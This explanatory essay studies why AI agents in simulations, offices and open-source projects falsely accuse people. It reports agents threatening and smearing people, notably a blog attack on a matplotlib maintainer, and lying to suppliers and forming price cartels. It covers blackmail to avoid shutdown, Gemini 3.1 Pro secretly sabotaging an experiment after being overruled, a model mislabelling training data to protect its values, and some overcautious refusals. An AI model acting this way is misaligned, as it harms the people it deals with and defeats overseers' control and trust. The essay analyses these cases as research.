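Andon Labs did not compare agents working in groups with agents working alone, so it has not shown that two agents encourage each other in this way. They plausibly could, since each reads the other's excited messages and neither has any reason to calm down. But the refund passage was one agent's own reasoning, and Claude 3.5 Haiku escalated to "quantum nuclear" language in the simulation with only a sub-agent present. Andon Labs also saw no agent try to gain power in the way its language suggested.

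These agents had good reason to suspect their customers, because people at each site tried to trick them, often several times a day. Some copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each, although a person still had to approve the purchase and no order went through. Yet none of the published examples shows an agent accusing a customer of anything. In most of them, the agent gives away too much or invents something to please the person it is talking to.

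### The colleague who did not exist

Claudius, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, became hostile toward people who corrected it about a conversation it had invented. Anthropic had put the agent in charge of its office shop for about a month, with Andon Labs staff restocking the shelves. On the afternoon of March 31, 2025, Claudius said it had discussed restocking plans with Sarah at Andon Labs, but nobody of that name worked there.

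When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius became "quite irked", in Anthropic's words, and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". Overnight, it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its contract with Andon Labs.

The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. This alarmed Claudius, and it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

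Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes describe a meeting with security, also invented, at which it was told that someone had modified it as a joke to believe it was human. Claudius gave the staff this explanation and went back to running the shop.

The conversation never happened, so Claudius's false belief did not come from misreading a signal from its environment. But once Claudius treated the conversation as real, it took the employee's denial as a reason to distrust Andon Labs, just as Bing and Gemini 3 took a correct date for a trick. Its threat to look for another contractor was fairly mild. Claudius's instructions described it as the owner of the business, and an owner might reasonably do the same if a contractor denied a real conversation.

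Anthropic briefly describes Claudius as suspicious of Andon Labs but does not publish the full exchange, so it is unclear whether Claudius accused the employee of lying. Claudius may have emailed security for help with its own confusion rather than to complain about anyone.

Claudius recovered without discovering the truth. Its new story was as false as the old one and still blamed someone else, but only for playing a joke. This may have made it easier to stop arguing, since Claudius could accept that it was not human without treating anyone as an enemy.

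Anthropic's account is first-hand and gives dates, but the company does not know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. It acknowledges that parts of the setup were somewhat deceptive. Claudius's instructions said it was using email when it was using Slack, and Andon Labs was secretly acting as its wholesaler. Claudius therefore had some grounds for distrust, although nothing published connects the deception to Sarah. The email tool could not send real messages, which limited what Claudius could do to anyone outside the project.

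### How misclicks became an enemy

The longest record of an agent blaming its surroundings for its own mistakes comes from AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest. Models from several companies each get a computer with internet access and share a group chat, and staff give them a new goal every few weeks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has taken part since April 2025.

In an early contest to sell merchandise, Gemini reported that a "Publish" button did not respond and that a drawing program opened whenever it tried to continue. It then published an article titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". Staff looked at its computer and found that it had been clicking in the wrong places. AI Village's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* prints Gemini's account of the contest with corrections from staff, who note that Gemini had emailed their help desk before publishing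 the article and ignored the reply.

Gemini's terminal, the window for typing commands, did have a real fault at one point. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, explains that Gemini recorded repeated errors in its memory and so came to expect that the next misclick was a system bug too. The real fault would have made the others in its notes more convincing. The false beliefs about deliveries grew stronger in the same way, with an agent treating its own notes as evidence.

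Gemini had so far blamed software, but it began to blame people during a chess tournament, according to Kozobarich and Horwitz in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*. On the last day, Gemini asked the help desk to fix "game-breaking bugs", and staff told it to do its best with workarounds. Gemini accused them of not taking its report seriously, called their behaviour "deeply disappointing" and left the tournament. Kozobarich and Horwitz are outside observers who describe their account as far from rigorous, but they watched the agents for many hours.

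In 2026, Gemini claimed in its "Hostile Environment Manifesto" to have "irrefutable proof" of a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system", according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*. On June 22, staff asked all the other agents to help.

According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), Gemini wanted to install Hyphanet, a censorship-resistant network, so that it could publish the manifesto there. It believed that a network blockade was stopping it, and searched the web for a tool to change the settings of its firewall, the program that filters network traffic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote this summary, which comes with a warning that it may contain errors but quotes several of Gemini's messages directly.

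The search worked normally. Gemini took this as evidence that the enemy was filtering its traffic by keyword and that its query had been specific enough to get through. By this reasoning, a failed search would be evidence of blocking and a successful one evidence of the enemy's carelessness, so no result could count against the theory.

The other agents recommended a few simple tests before Gemini touched the firewall. Claude Opus 4.6 also pointed out that the blocked connections Gemini had found were ordinary firewall behaviour. Gemini fetched a web page and simulated installing a program, and both worked. It wrote that this "conclusively disproves my network blockade hypothesis" and formally withdrew its claim about an adversary. AI Village says the correction took nine minutes, while the AI-written summary gives about three hours for the whole change, including installing Hyphanet afterwards.

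Gemini ran the tests itself, which may have mattered because it did not have to take anyone's word for the result. Social pressure could also have contributed, since Gemini was hearing from up to fifteen other agents, many of whom told it plainly that there was no enemy.

Accounts differ on how long the correction lasted. AI Village reports that it was still in Gemini's memory a week later, although Gemini had gone back to calling every difficulty a bug. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, another AI-written summary, which covers events up to November 2026, describes the correction as short-lived. It reports that Gemini later announced that it had found an "unauthorized" fake story, which turned out to be its own work. Gemini also reported that a website's search and filters were "completely broken", then conceded that its testing method was flawed.

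The summary also mentions that Gemini accused other agents of sabotage over innocent code changes, but Gemini may have had good reason to be suspicious. In March 2026, the agents played the game described in AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026). Each day, any agent that rolled a one on a virtual die secretly became a saboteur and tried to hide references to eggs in the shared code. The others had to find the saboteurs and vote them out, so suspecting other agents was part of the task. The summary doesn't date Gemini's accusations, but if Gemini made them during the game, they were reasonable guesses that happened to be wrong.

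A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, also compiled a list of supposed bugs. AI Digest's *Gemini 3 Pro* reports that the model withdrew the list and apologised as soon as a staff member explained that most of the bugs were user error, and quotes it as writing, "The environment is stable. We are clumsy."

Kozobarich and Horwitz describe a less graceful response to one such correction. They report that Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs. When the attempt failed, it recorded in its memory that it had disproved the bugs itself, without mentioning the staff member who had corrected it. Asking for a test was sensible, since staff can be wrong too. But the omission left Gemini 3 Pro with one less reason to listen to that person next time.

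False beliefs about bugs also spread between agents. Tekofsky reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's claims led other agents to doubt their own computers. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe Claude agents giving up on tasks they could have done, and agents coming to believe that the staff were gaslighting them. The agents once agreed, wrongly, that the staff had not spoken to them for two months. An agent that checks its suspicion with other agents can therefore become more certain of it if those agents have been reading its messages.

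AI Village can show that this is possible but not how common it is, because it runs only one continuing copy of each model. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro would develop the same habit. Gemini's recorded reasoning also may not show what drove its behavior. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a smaller model rewrites the reasoning before anyone sees it, perhaps adding some of the attitude.

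### An attack on a volunteer

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for operating AI agents with little supervision. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the contribution. In *WTF*, Mossdorf quotes him explaining that the agent's website identified it as an AI and that the task was for human contributors.

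The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In it, the agent complained that the project had accepted a 25 percent speed gain from Shambaugh but refused its own 36 percent gain, and described him as obsessed with performance. Willison (2026) reproduces the comment in which the agent sent Shambaugh the link and added, "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

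Shambaugh had turned the agent away for being an AI, and said so, but the agent invented the prejudice. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, to limit the work for its volunteers. He had set this task aside to teach new programmers, and had spent longer writing it up than he would have spent making the change. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would not have accepted it from anyone.

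The agent attacked the motives of the person applying the rule. It could fairly have criticized the rule itself, since many people disagree about whether projects should accept code from AI agents. Unlike the agents in the vending-machine simulation, it had not lost track of its situation, so an agent can make this kind of accusation even when it knows exactly what happened.

A day later, the agent published an apology, admitting it had "crossed a line" and promising to read project guidelines more carefully. In the passages Mossdorf quotes, it apologizes for its conduct but does not withdraw the claim of prejudice. The original post stayed online. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked to its post rather than to his account or the full discussion.

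The agent's operator later came forward anonymously in a statement that Shambaugh reproduces. They describe a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs, write often on its blog and manage its own reminders. When it reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They deny ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the negative reaction, they told it to "act more professional".

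The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". Another instruction was not to be an asshole. Shambaugh finds the file remarkably tame, and it contains nothing like the elaborate prompts people use to get around a model's safety training.

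Still, the line about bullying gave the agent a ready-made interpretation of being refused. Wu and Shi found that one sentence about a grudge made a model much more likely to see malice, and this file contained several sentences encouraging the agent to expect opposition and fight it. OpenClaw agents can edit this file, and the operator did not know when the instruction not to stand down had appeared, so the agent may have added or changed it.

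Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human was only pretending to be an AI. The agent's activity on GitHub, the website where the project keeps its code, supports the first explanation. According to Shambaugh, it worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. Researching and writing the post also took less time than a person would have needed.

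This is good evidence that a program was running, but a person could have sent it a short instruction at any time. Willison thinks an OpenClaw agent might well write such a post unprompted, but notes that it would also be very easy to tell one to do so. The operator switched between models from several companies, so nobody outside knows which model wrote the post. The agent commented that its operator gave it guidance only after the incident, but it also claimed in that comment to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh gives the comment little weight. The operator's logs might show whether anyone told the agent to write the post, but Shambaugh has seen only what the agent did in public.

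## Does the escalation come from the misreading or from a motive?

The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh knew what had happened to its contribution. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's blog post as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. If that is right, the agent had a motive, and its escalation did not require a factual error. The agent that reported a $2 fee to the FBI was wrong about almost everything, and a motive is much harder to identify.

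One explanation of such cases is that the agent acts roughly as a wronged party would, but on a false belief. A shopkeeper who closed a business and then saw money leaving its account would complain, and might eventually call the police. On this explanation, correcting the agent's belief in time would have prevented the accusation.

The other explanation is that the agent escalates mainly because of a motive, and the misreading only gives it an occasion to do so. The motive might be pressure from a goal, such as keeping a business alive, or a disposition to threaten and coerce that is stronger in some models than in others. If so, the agent would find another occasion even if someone corrected its mistake. "Motive" here means only a tendency to act towards some outcome, and doesn't imply feelings.

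### What the misreading explains

In the vending-machine cases, each agent's accusation matched its mistake. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent thought its business had closed, so it complained about charges made after the closure. Claude 3.5 Haiku thought its supplier had shipped nothing, so it demanded its money back. An agent with a general urge to accuse could have picked other targets, such as the sub-agent that kept reporting errors. But an agent looking for a pretext would also choose one that fitted its beliefs, so the misreading explains whom each agent accused better than why it accused anyone.

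The Sonnet agent also had little to gain. It made its accusation after giving up on the business, when only $2 a day was at stake. The pressure had been greatest earlier, when it thought the business was about to collapse, but in its published emails from that time it only asked for help or announced the closure.

Even that earlier pressure arose because the agent misunderstood the bankruptcy rule. A false belief can therefore create the goal pressure that the motive account relies on, and correcting the belief would also remove the pressure.

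Haiku's case is less clear. The $30,926.50 it demanded was nearly 14 times the average final net worth of the best model in the test, so a successful threat would have been very profitable. But Haiku allowed only one second for payment, which is a poor way to collect money.

Some agents stopped once they had the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so after testing its own network connection, and many of the agents with conflicting software orders did so after recognising the conflict. Neither case was a controlled test, so something other than the facts may have helped them stop.

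Lynch and colleagues provide a comparison in which the wrongdoing was real. They placed models in invented workplaces, and another model controlled how each scenario developed. In one scenario, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of Marcus, a founder who was closing his company and had hidden a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. During one run, the agent found the records and told the lawyer handling the closure. Marcus told it to stop taking actions, but it later warned the investors.

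A model that reports a real fraud to outsiders might well report an imaginary one too. This tendency and a false belief may therefore be enough to explain the FBI email. The comparison is only suggestive, because GPT-5.5 is a different model and often did the opposite. In 13 of 20 runs, it altered company records that could have been evidence against Marcus.

### Why the same mistake did not always lead to threats

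The misreading alone can't explain the escalation, because o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro made much the same mistake about a delivery and accused nobody. One looked for help and the other expressed despair.

A defender of the misreading account could reply that these agents did not share all of the accusers' beliefs. The Sonnet agent also thought it had closed its business, and Haiku thought its supplier had kept the money. Perhaps o3-mini would have threatened someone too if it had believed either.

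That is a fair reply, but it doesn't explain why Haiku concluded that the supplier was cheating while o3-mini looked for someone to fix the problem. Both started with goods that had not arrived yet, so something other than the late delivery must explain their different responses. It could be a difference between the models, something else in their context, or chance, since each model had only five runs.

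Haiku also dismissed its supplier's response as evasive. An agent that treats a denial as further proof of guilt will not always stop when told the truth. The cause may still be a fault in how the agent weighs evidence rather than a wish to coerce anyone. Such a fault also seems to explain why Gemini 3 mistook genuine news articles for forgeries.

Haiku's false belief explains why it complained and why it targeted the supplier, but the size of its demand is harder to explain. Even if the supplier had kept the money, it would not have owed Haiku another $30,500.

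Experiments can change how readily a model coerces people without changing the facts. In *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, Hryszko (2026) ran 3,000 trials with four models, changing how the instructions framed the model's relationship with people but not its goals or constraints. Coercive outputs from Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 41.5 to 19.0 percent. The reduction was about 22 percentage points when the model could reason in a scratchpad first and 7.4 points when it could not.

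Hryszko attributes the coercion to training that rewards models both for pleasing users and for suspecting them. He thinks a model tries to please people until a threat makes that strategy fail, then turns to coercion. In the experiment, changing the framing reduced coercion by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the other models produced too little coercion to show a comparable drop. The experiment did not test whether the training Hryszko describes causes the coercion.

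He also cites a 2025 study by Gomez, in which ten models had the option to blackmail someone. Giving them an independently run channel for raising concerns cut the blackmail rate from 38.73 to 1.21 percent. The Sonnet agent had no comparable channel and spent much of its run writing to departments that did not exist.

Gomez also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 sometimes used sensitive information coercively when nothing threatened them or their goals. This is better evidence of a disposition to coerce than most blackmail tests provide, because goal pressure can't explain the behavior.

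### Misconduct by agents that had the facts right

Andon Labs' second simulation, Vending-Bench 2, gives agents more opportunities to misbehave without being confused. According to Andon Labs, each agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make money. Suppliers may overcharge or switch the terms of a deal, deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The agents also have better note-taking and reminder tools than in the original test.

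The instructions tell the agent that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Epoch AI reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, far more than any model has made.

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents operate machines at the same location. The agents can email and trade with one another, but each has its own score.

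Claude Opus 5 set a record in July 2026 with an average of $11,182. Andon Labs' leaderboard lists this as the average of five solo runs, although TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes it to the July competition. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 came second in that competition with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

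The agents in that competition knew that their rivals were AI models, though each used a human name. In *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian account based on TechCrunch's reporting, Сизов (2026) describes how Sol persuaded the others to agree to sell drinks for at least $2.15, then immediately lowered its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

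Opus 5 accurately accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report Sol to management, because undercutting a rival was competition and not fraud. But when Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified.

Sol's complaint resembles the accusations from confused agents, but Sol had broken the agreement first and had every reason to know it. It also stood to gain if management punished its rival. An agent can therefore make an accusation to harm a rival without being mistaken about what happened. In its reply to Sol, Opus 5 judged that the matter did not call for a report, even though it had suffered a real loss.

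Opus 5 was not well behaved in general. TechRepublic reports that it invented rival bids when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 truces, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six games, while Sol paid $655 and still won. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens, with no clear penalty.

A false price in an email could be an honest mistake. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 for each soda. Thirteen steps later, it told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discounted price it had requested but failed to get. The new supplier matched the false price.

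The same article and the leaderboard allow a comparison between models with the same goal:

| Model | Average solo balance | Conduct reported by Andon Labs |
|---|---:|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
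| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

All five models had the same instruction to maximise their balance, yet the most successful one never lied, so the instruction alone can't explain the lies. An older model provides similar evidence. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports less price-fixing than in earlier Claude models, and no sign of the deceptive negotiation previously found in them.

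This is good evidence that models differ in disposition. But lying about prices and refusing refunds save money, whereas the FBI email could only waste time. A model that cheats for profit may not be more likely to imagine that someone has cheated it.

Anthropic's studies of agentic misalignment test for this kind of deliberate misconduct in other settings. The term covers cases in which a model pursues its own aim against its instructions. In the 2025 study, models blackmailed people in fictional companies to avoid being shut down. According to Hryszko, some did so even when the model due to replace them had the same goals. The scenarios did threaten these models with shutdown, so the blackmail didn't require a misreading.

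In the 2026 study, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that would remove part of another model's ability to report on itself. The project lead heard the objection twice and decided to go ahead. Gemini reasoned that the team would just restart a cancelled job, so it secretly replaced the necessary data with zeros. The run appeared to succeed, and Gemini reported no problems until the lead asked specifically about changes.

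Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. Ten of the other eleven models never intervened secretly in 200 runs, though many blocked or changed the experiment and said so. The researchers looked for scenarios that would produce failures and developed this one partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these numbers don't measure how often this would happen at work.

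These cases show that misconduct does not require a misreading, but they don't rule out that a misreading mattered when there was one. Similarly, a dropped match may have started a particular house fire, even though some fires start in the wiring and most dropped matches go out.

### Could the agent be playing a part?

A third possibility is that the agent is continuing a story about a cheated shopkeeper, in which the next letter has to be angrier than the last. It would then neither believe it had been wronged nor want to coerce anyone.

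Much in the vending-machine traces fits this view. The Sonnet agent first reported a crime and later issued a declaration in the name of the universe. Haiku signed its one-second ultimatum "John Johnson", and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote about itself as a character. But the program may have supplied part of the role. The Vending-Bench 2 instructions, for example, name the agent Charles Paxton.

This idea has two versions. In one, the agent recognises that it is in a simulation and acts as though nothing is at stake. In the other, it continues the kind of text already in its context, without representing the events as real or fictional.

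Newer models sometimes use the fact that they are in a simulation as an excuse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". The model also called price-fixing wrong "even in a simulation", then proposed it later in the run. But it did not treat everything as permitted, and it refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to make it.

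The published excerpts from the FBI case contain no such excuse. The agent treats its money and the crime as real throughout. This counts against the first version but not the second, because a character in a story also treats its troubles as real.

Blackmail tests give similar evidence. Hryszko reports that models in Anthropic's 2025 study resorted to blackmail more often when their written reasoning treated the scenario as real. If they had done so mainly because they thought it was a game, they should have blackmailed less often when they treated it as real. In the 2026 sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted secretly in 7 of the 12 runs in which it said it might be in a test, and in 4 of the other 8. With only 20 runs, that difference means very little.

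Recognising a test can also make a model behave better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. When a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34 to 7 percent, while cheating by Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

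The line told the model both that its surroundings were artificial and that someone was measuring its behaviour. These two facts could have opposite effects, since a model may give less weight to simulated customers but more to a researcher who is watching. The work measured cheating rather than accusations, and peralice describes it as very tentative.

Test awareness can itself cause false alarms. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings, describes Fable 5.2 running a vending machine while remembering details from the original paper about the simulation. Fable 5.2 suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt, took customer complaints for test questions, and doubted that its trading partners were genuine.

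The agent was partly right to be suspicious, because Andon Labs had designed the simulation to include failing suppliers and demands for refunds. But its suspicion led it to place only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices, and it finished twelfth. This looks more like excessive caution than a grievance. A shopkeeper in a story about fraud would probably have reacted more dramatically.

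Nobody knows how much awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour overall. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema points out that Anthropic linked this awareness to a choice the model made in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but said little about how those choices changed.

The second version of the role-play idea is harder to rule out, and it partly overlaps with the misreading account. A false belief such as "the supplier has robbed me" could give the model the role it then plays. A correction might also have to fit the story, as Claudius's invented April Fool's joke did.

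### How to find out

Researchers could continue a saved trace many times from just before the first accusation. They could correct the agent's false belief in some copies and add an irrelevant message of the same length to the others. If the accusations disappear only in the corrected copies, the false belief was causing them.

The reverse test would start with an agent that is trading normally. Researchers would give it the false belief that its business had closed, or that a supplier had kept its money, and see whether it makes threats. A comparison group could receive equally bad news that no one could be blamed for, such as a flood in the storeroom.

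| Change to the run | If the misreading drives escalation | If a motive drives it | If the agent is playing a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the false belief | Accusations stop | Accusations continue or find a new target | Accusations stop if the correction fits the story |
| Plant the belief in a calm run | Accusations begin in most models | Accusations begin mainly in models prone to coercion | Accusations begin if the belief suggests a dramatic role |
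| Reduce the pressure to make money | Little change | Fewer accusations if goal pressure is the motive | Little change |
| Rewrite earlier messages in a dry style | Little change | Little change | Fewer and milder accusations |

Mixed results are likely. For example, correcting the mistaken belief might stop the accusations in every model, while planting the same belief produces threats in only two. That would mean the belief and the disposition were both needed for escalation.

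The researchers would have to check that a correction had changed the agent's belief. Haiku's inbox probably already contained a notice that its goods had arrived, so another email might not change its mind. A better sign that it believed the goods had arrived would be if it told its sub-agent to stock the machine. If it did that and still demanded $30,000 from the supplier, that would be strong evidence against the misreading account.

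Five runs per model would not be enough. Suppose the correction reduces the share of runs with an accusation from 50 to 20 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 39 runs in each group. Starting from a saved trace would reduce the computation needed, because they would not have to simulate the early days again.

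Backlund and Petersson varied the pressure on GPT-4o mini by starting it with $100, $500 or $2,500. Counting accusations in those runs would have given a first indication of whether agents with less money are quicker to blame someone.

Existing studies cover parts of the proposed experiment. Abdurahman and colleagues planted a sense of threat in their simulated townspeople, but the statements they used described a feeling as well as a fact, and the agents were not running a business or trying to finish a job. Wang and colleagues corrected agents' false beliefs about a simulated household, but those agents had nobody to accuse.

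The mislabelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues is the cleanest test of motive. They asked models to judge only whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed the instruction in each of 18 transcripts. It had refused on ethical grounds in all of them, so the correct answer was always no.

When Claude Mythos Preview was told that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to behave that way, it gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of 90 attempts. The figure fell to 16.7 percent when the opposite label carried that consequence, and it was 27.8 percent when no consequence was stated. The transcripts were the same each time, so the model's errors depended heavily on what it was told its answer would cause.

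One Sonnet 4.6 judge also described the labelling request as "a sophisticated attack on the training pipeline itself". It understood the task and objected to its consequence, then attributed the request to an attacker. The motive may have led to the suspicion, rather than the suspicion to the motive. An agent that stands to lose something it values may be quicker to decide that it is under attack.

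A stricter definition of the labels cut Mythos Preview's wrong answers from 85.6 to 6.7 percent, but the model then usually declined to give a valid label. The motive apparently remained, but the model expressed it by refusing openly. A corrected vending-machine agent might similarly stop accusing its supplier but still refuse to trade.

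## How can an agent stay alert to real wrongs without inventing them?

Making agents less suspicious would prevent some false accusations, but it would also make them easier to cheat. In Vending-Bench 2, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. It once paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, then learned that the supplier had gone out of business. Tangermann reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that the model also paid $2.40 for cans of soda, which Claude Opus 5.5 later got for $1.00, though only by lying about what it was already paying.

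### A café that was easy to fool

In spring 2026, Andon Labs put an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, in charge of a Stockholm café with human baristas. In a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Petersson showed that the café had lost nearly $6,000 by early June, before fixed costs. Mona had spent $15,000 with suppliers and brought in only $9,000. Petersson also showed Andon Labs' explanation that the agent ordered too much and was easy to fool.

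One customer emailed Mona to say they had been given a 99% discount and to ask how to apply it. Mona didn't ask who had given it, and told the customer to mention the discount at the till, where a barista could change the price. Petersson says this kind of behaviour was part of the reason for replacing Gemini.

Over-ordering probably cost more than gullibility. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) lists orders for 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and some canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought this happened because old orders had dropped out of Mona's limited context window.

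This is a failure of state tracking, like the ones behind the false accusations. An agent that loses track of an order it placed might buy the same thing again, as Mona apparently did, or mistake the supplier's bill for fraud.

Forgetting can also cause an agent to miss a real wrong. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Luna, an agent that manages a shop in San Francisco. One of its employees was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy on lateness but forgotten it, and dismissed the worker only after someone reminded it of its own rules. Making Luna more suspicious would have been a poor remedy, since it mainly needed to remember its policy.

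Andon Labs replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was harder to fool but sometimes refused too much. An influencer who claimed to have 17,000 followers offered to promote the café in return for something free, and the agent said no. Petersson thinks the offer might have been worth taking, though nobody knows whether the promotion would have helped the café.

The café's results improved modestly after the change, but the comparison between the models isn't fair because Gemini had run the café during the publicity around its opening. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that in November the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days.

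### Two tests of trust

Anthropic tested both kinds of error in the same August 2026 research that included the software conflict. In one test, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, in a world it could not see. It relied on four scripted scouts, each reporting on part of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

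The researchers compared the agents with two simple rules. One was to believe every scout, and the other was to ignore the liar once two other scouts had contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet models fell to 62 percent, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent.

In the other test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew facts that the others didn't, and these pointed to the right one. To succeed, each agent had to share what only it knew and take the others' information seriously.

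Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 percent of 400 episodes. Groups using other models did so in 17 to 36 percent, which is worse than tossing a coin. When a single agent had all the facts, it was right nearly every time, so the groups failed because of how they shared and weighed information.

An agent does badly with the lying scout if it believes too easily, and in the group if it dismisses one colleague who disagrees with everyone else. Anthropic concludes that turning "a simple dial" towards trust or suspicion would reduce one error but worsen the other.

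Mythos 5 did best in both tests, which simply making an agent more or less suspicious could not achieve. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use to study alarms, explains how. An alarm has a threshold, the amount of evidence needed to set it off. Lowering the threshold catches more real wrongs but produces more false alarms. An alarm also has a sensitivity, which is how well it distinguishes real wrongs from harmless events. Higher sensitivity can reduce both missed wrongs and false alarms.

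An agent can become more sensitive by using its evidence better, as Mythos 5 apparently did, or by getting better evidence. For example, a supplier who has been paid has an interest in saying that the goods are on their way, so the supplier's word is weak evidence and a stock count is better. Anthropic makes a similar point about courts, which give less weight to testimony from interested parties but still protect a lone witness.

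These tests measured decisions about what to believe. The agent could stop relying on the lying scout without accusing it of anything, so the results don't show whether Mythos 5 would also be better at deciding when to complain. Anthropic says all the models it tested know in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but don't act on this unless prompted.

### How much evidence should each action need?

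Suppose an agent suspects that a supplier has kept its payment and sent nothing. Let p be the probability that this is true. If the supplier is honest, acting on the suspicion has a cost F, the cost of a false alarm. If the supplier is cheating, doing nothing has a cost M, the cost of a miss. Acting makes sense when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

This is the same as:

p > F / (F + M)

The costs below are invented, for an order worth about $270.

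| Action | Cost of acting if the supplier is honest (F) | Cost of not acting if the supplier is cheating (M) | Act if p is above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Check the storeroom again | $0.10 | $20 | 0.5% |
| Ask the supplier where the order is | $1 | $100 | 1% |
| Pause new orders from the supplier | $40 | $160 | 20% |
| Dispute the payment with the bank | $300 | $200 | 60% |
| Report the supplier to the police | $5,000 | $100 | 98% |

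Checking the storeroom takes a moment and changes nothing, so even a faint suspicion justifies it. A police report could harm an innocent person, and the agent can't take it back once an investigation has begun. The report is also unlikely to recover the money, so little is lost by not filing one. The odds that a crime occurred must be 10,000 times higher to justify the report than to justify the check.

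In the earlier delivery example, the chance that the delivery had failed was 2.2 percent if the storeroom was empty at 8 a.m. Even if every failed delivery were a theft, this would justify looking again and asking the supplier, but none of the other steps. Those two steps take little effort, and they are the ones that bring in new evidence. If the agent looks again that evening and finds the goods, it has no reason to go further.

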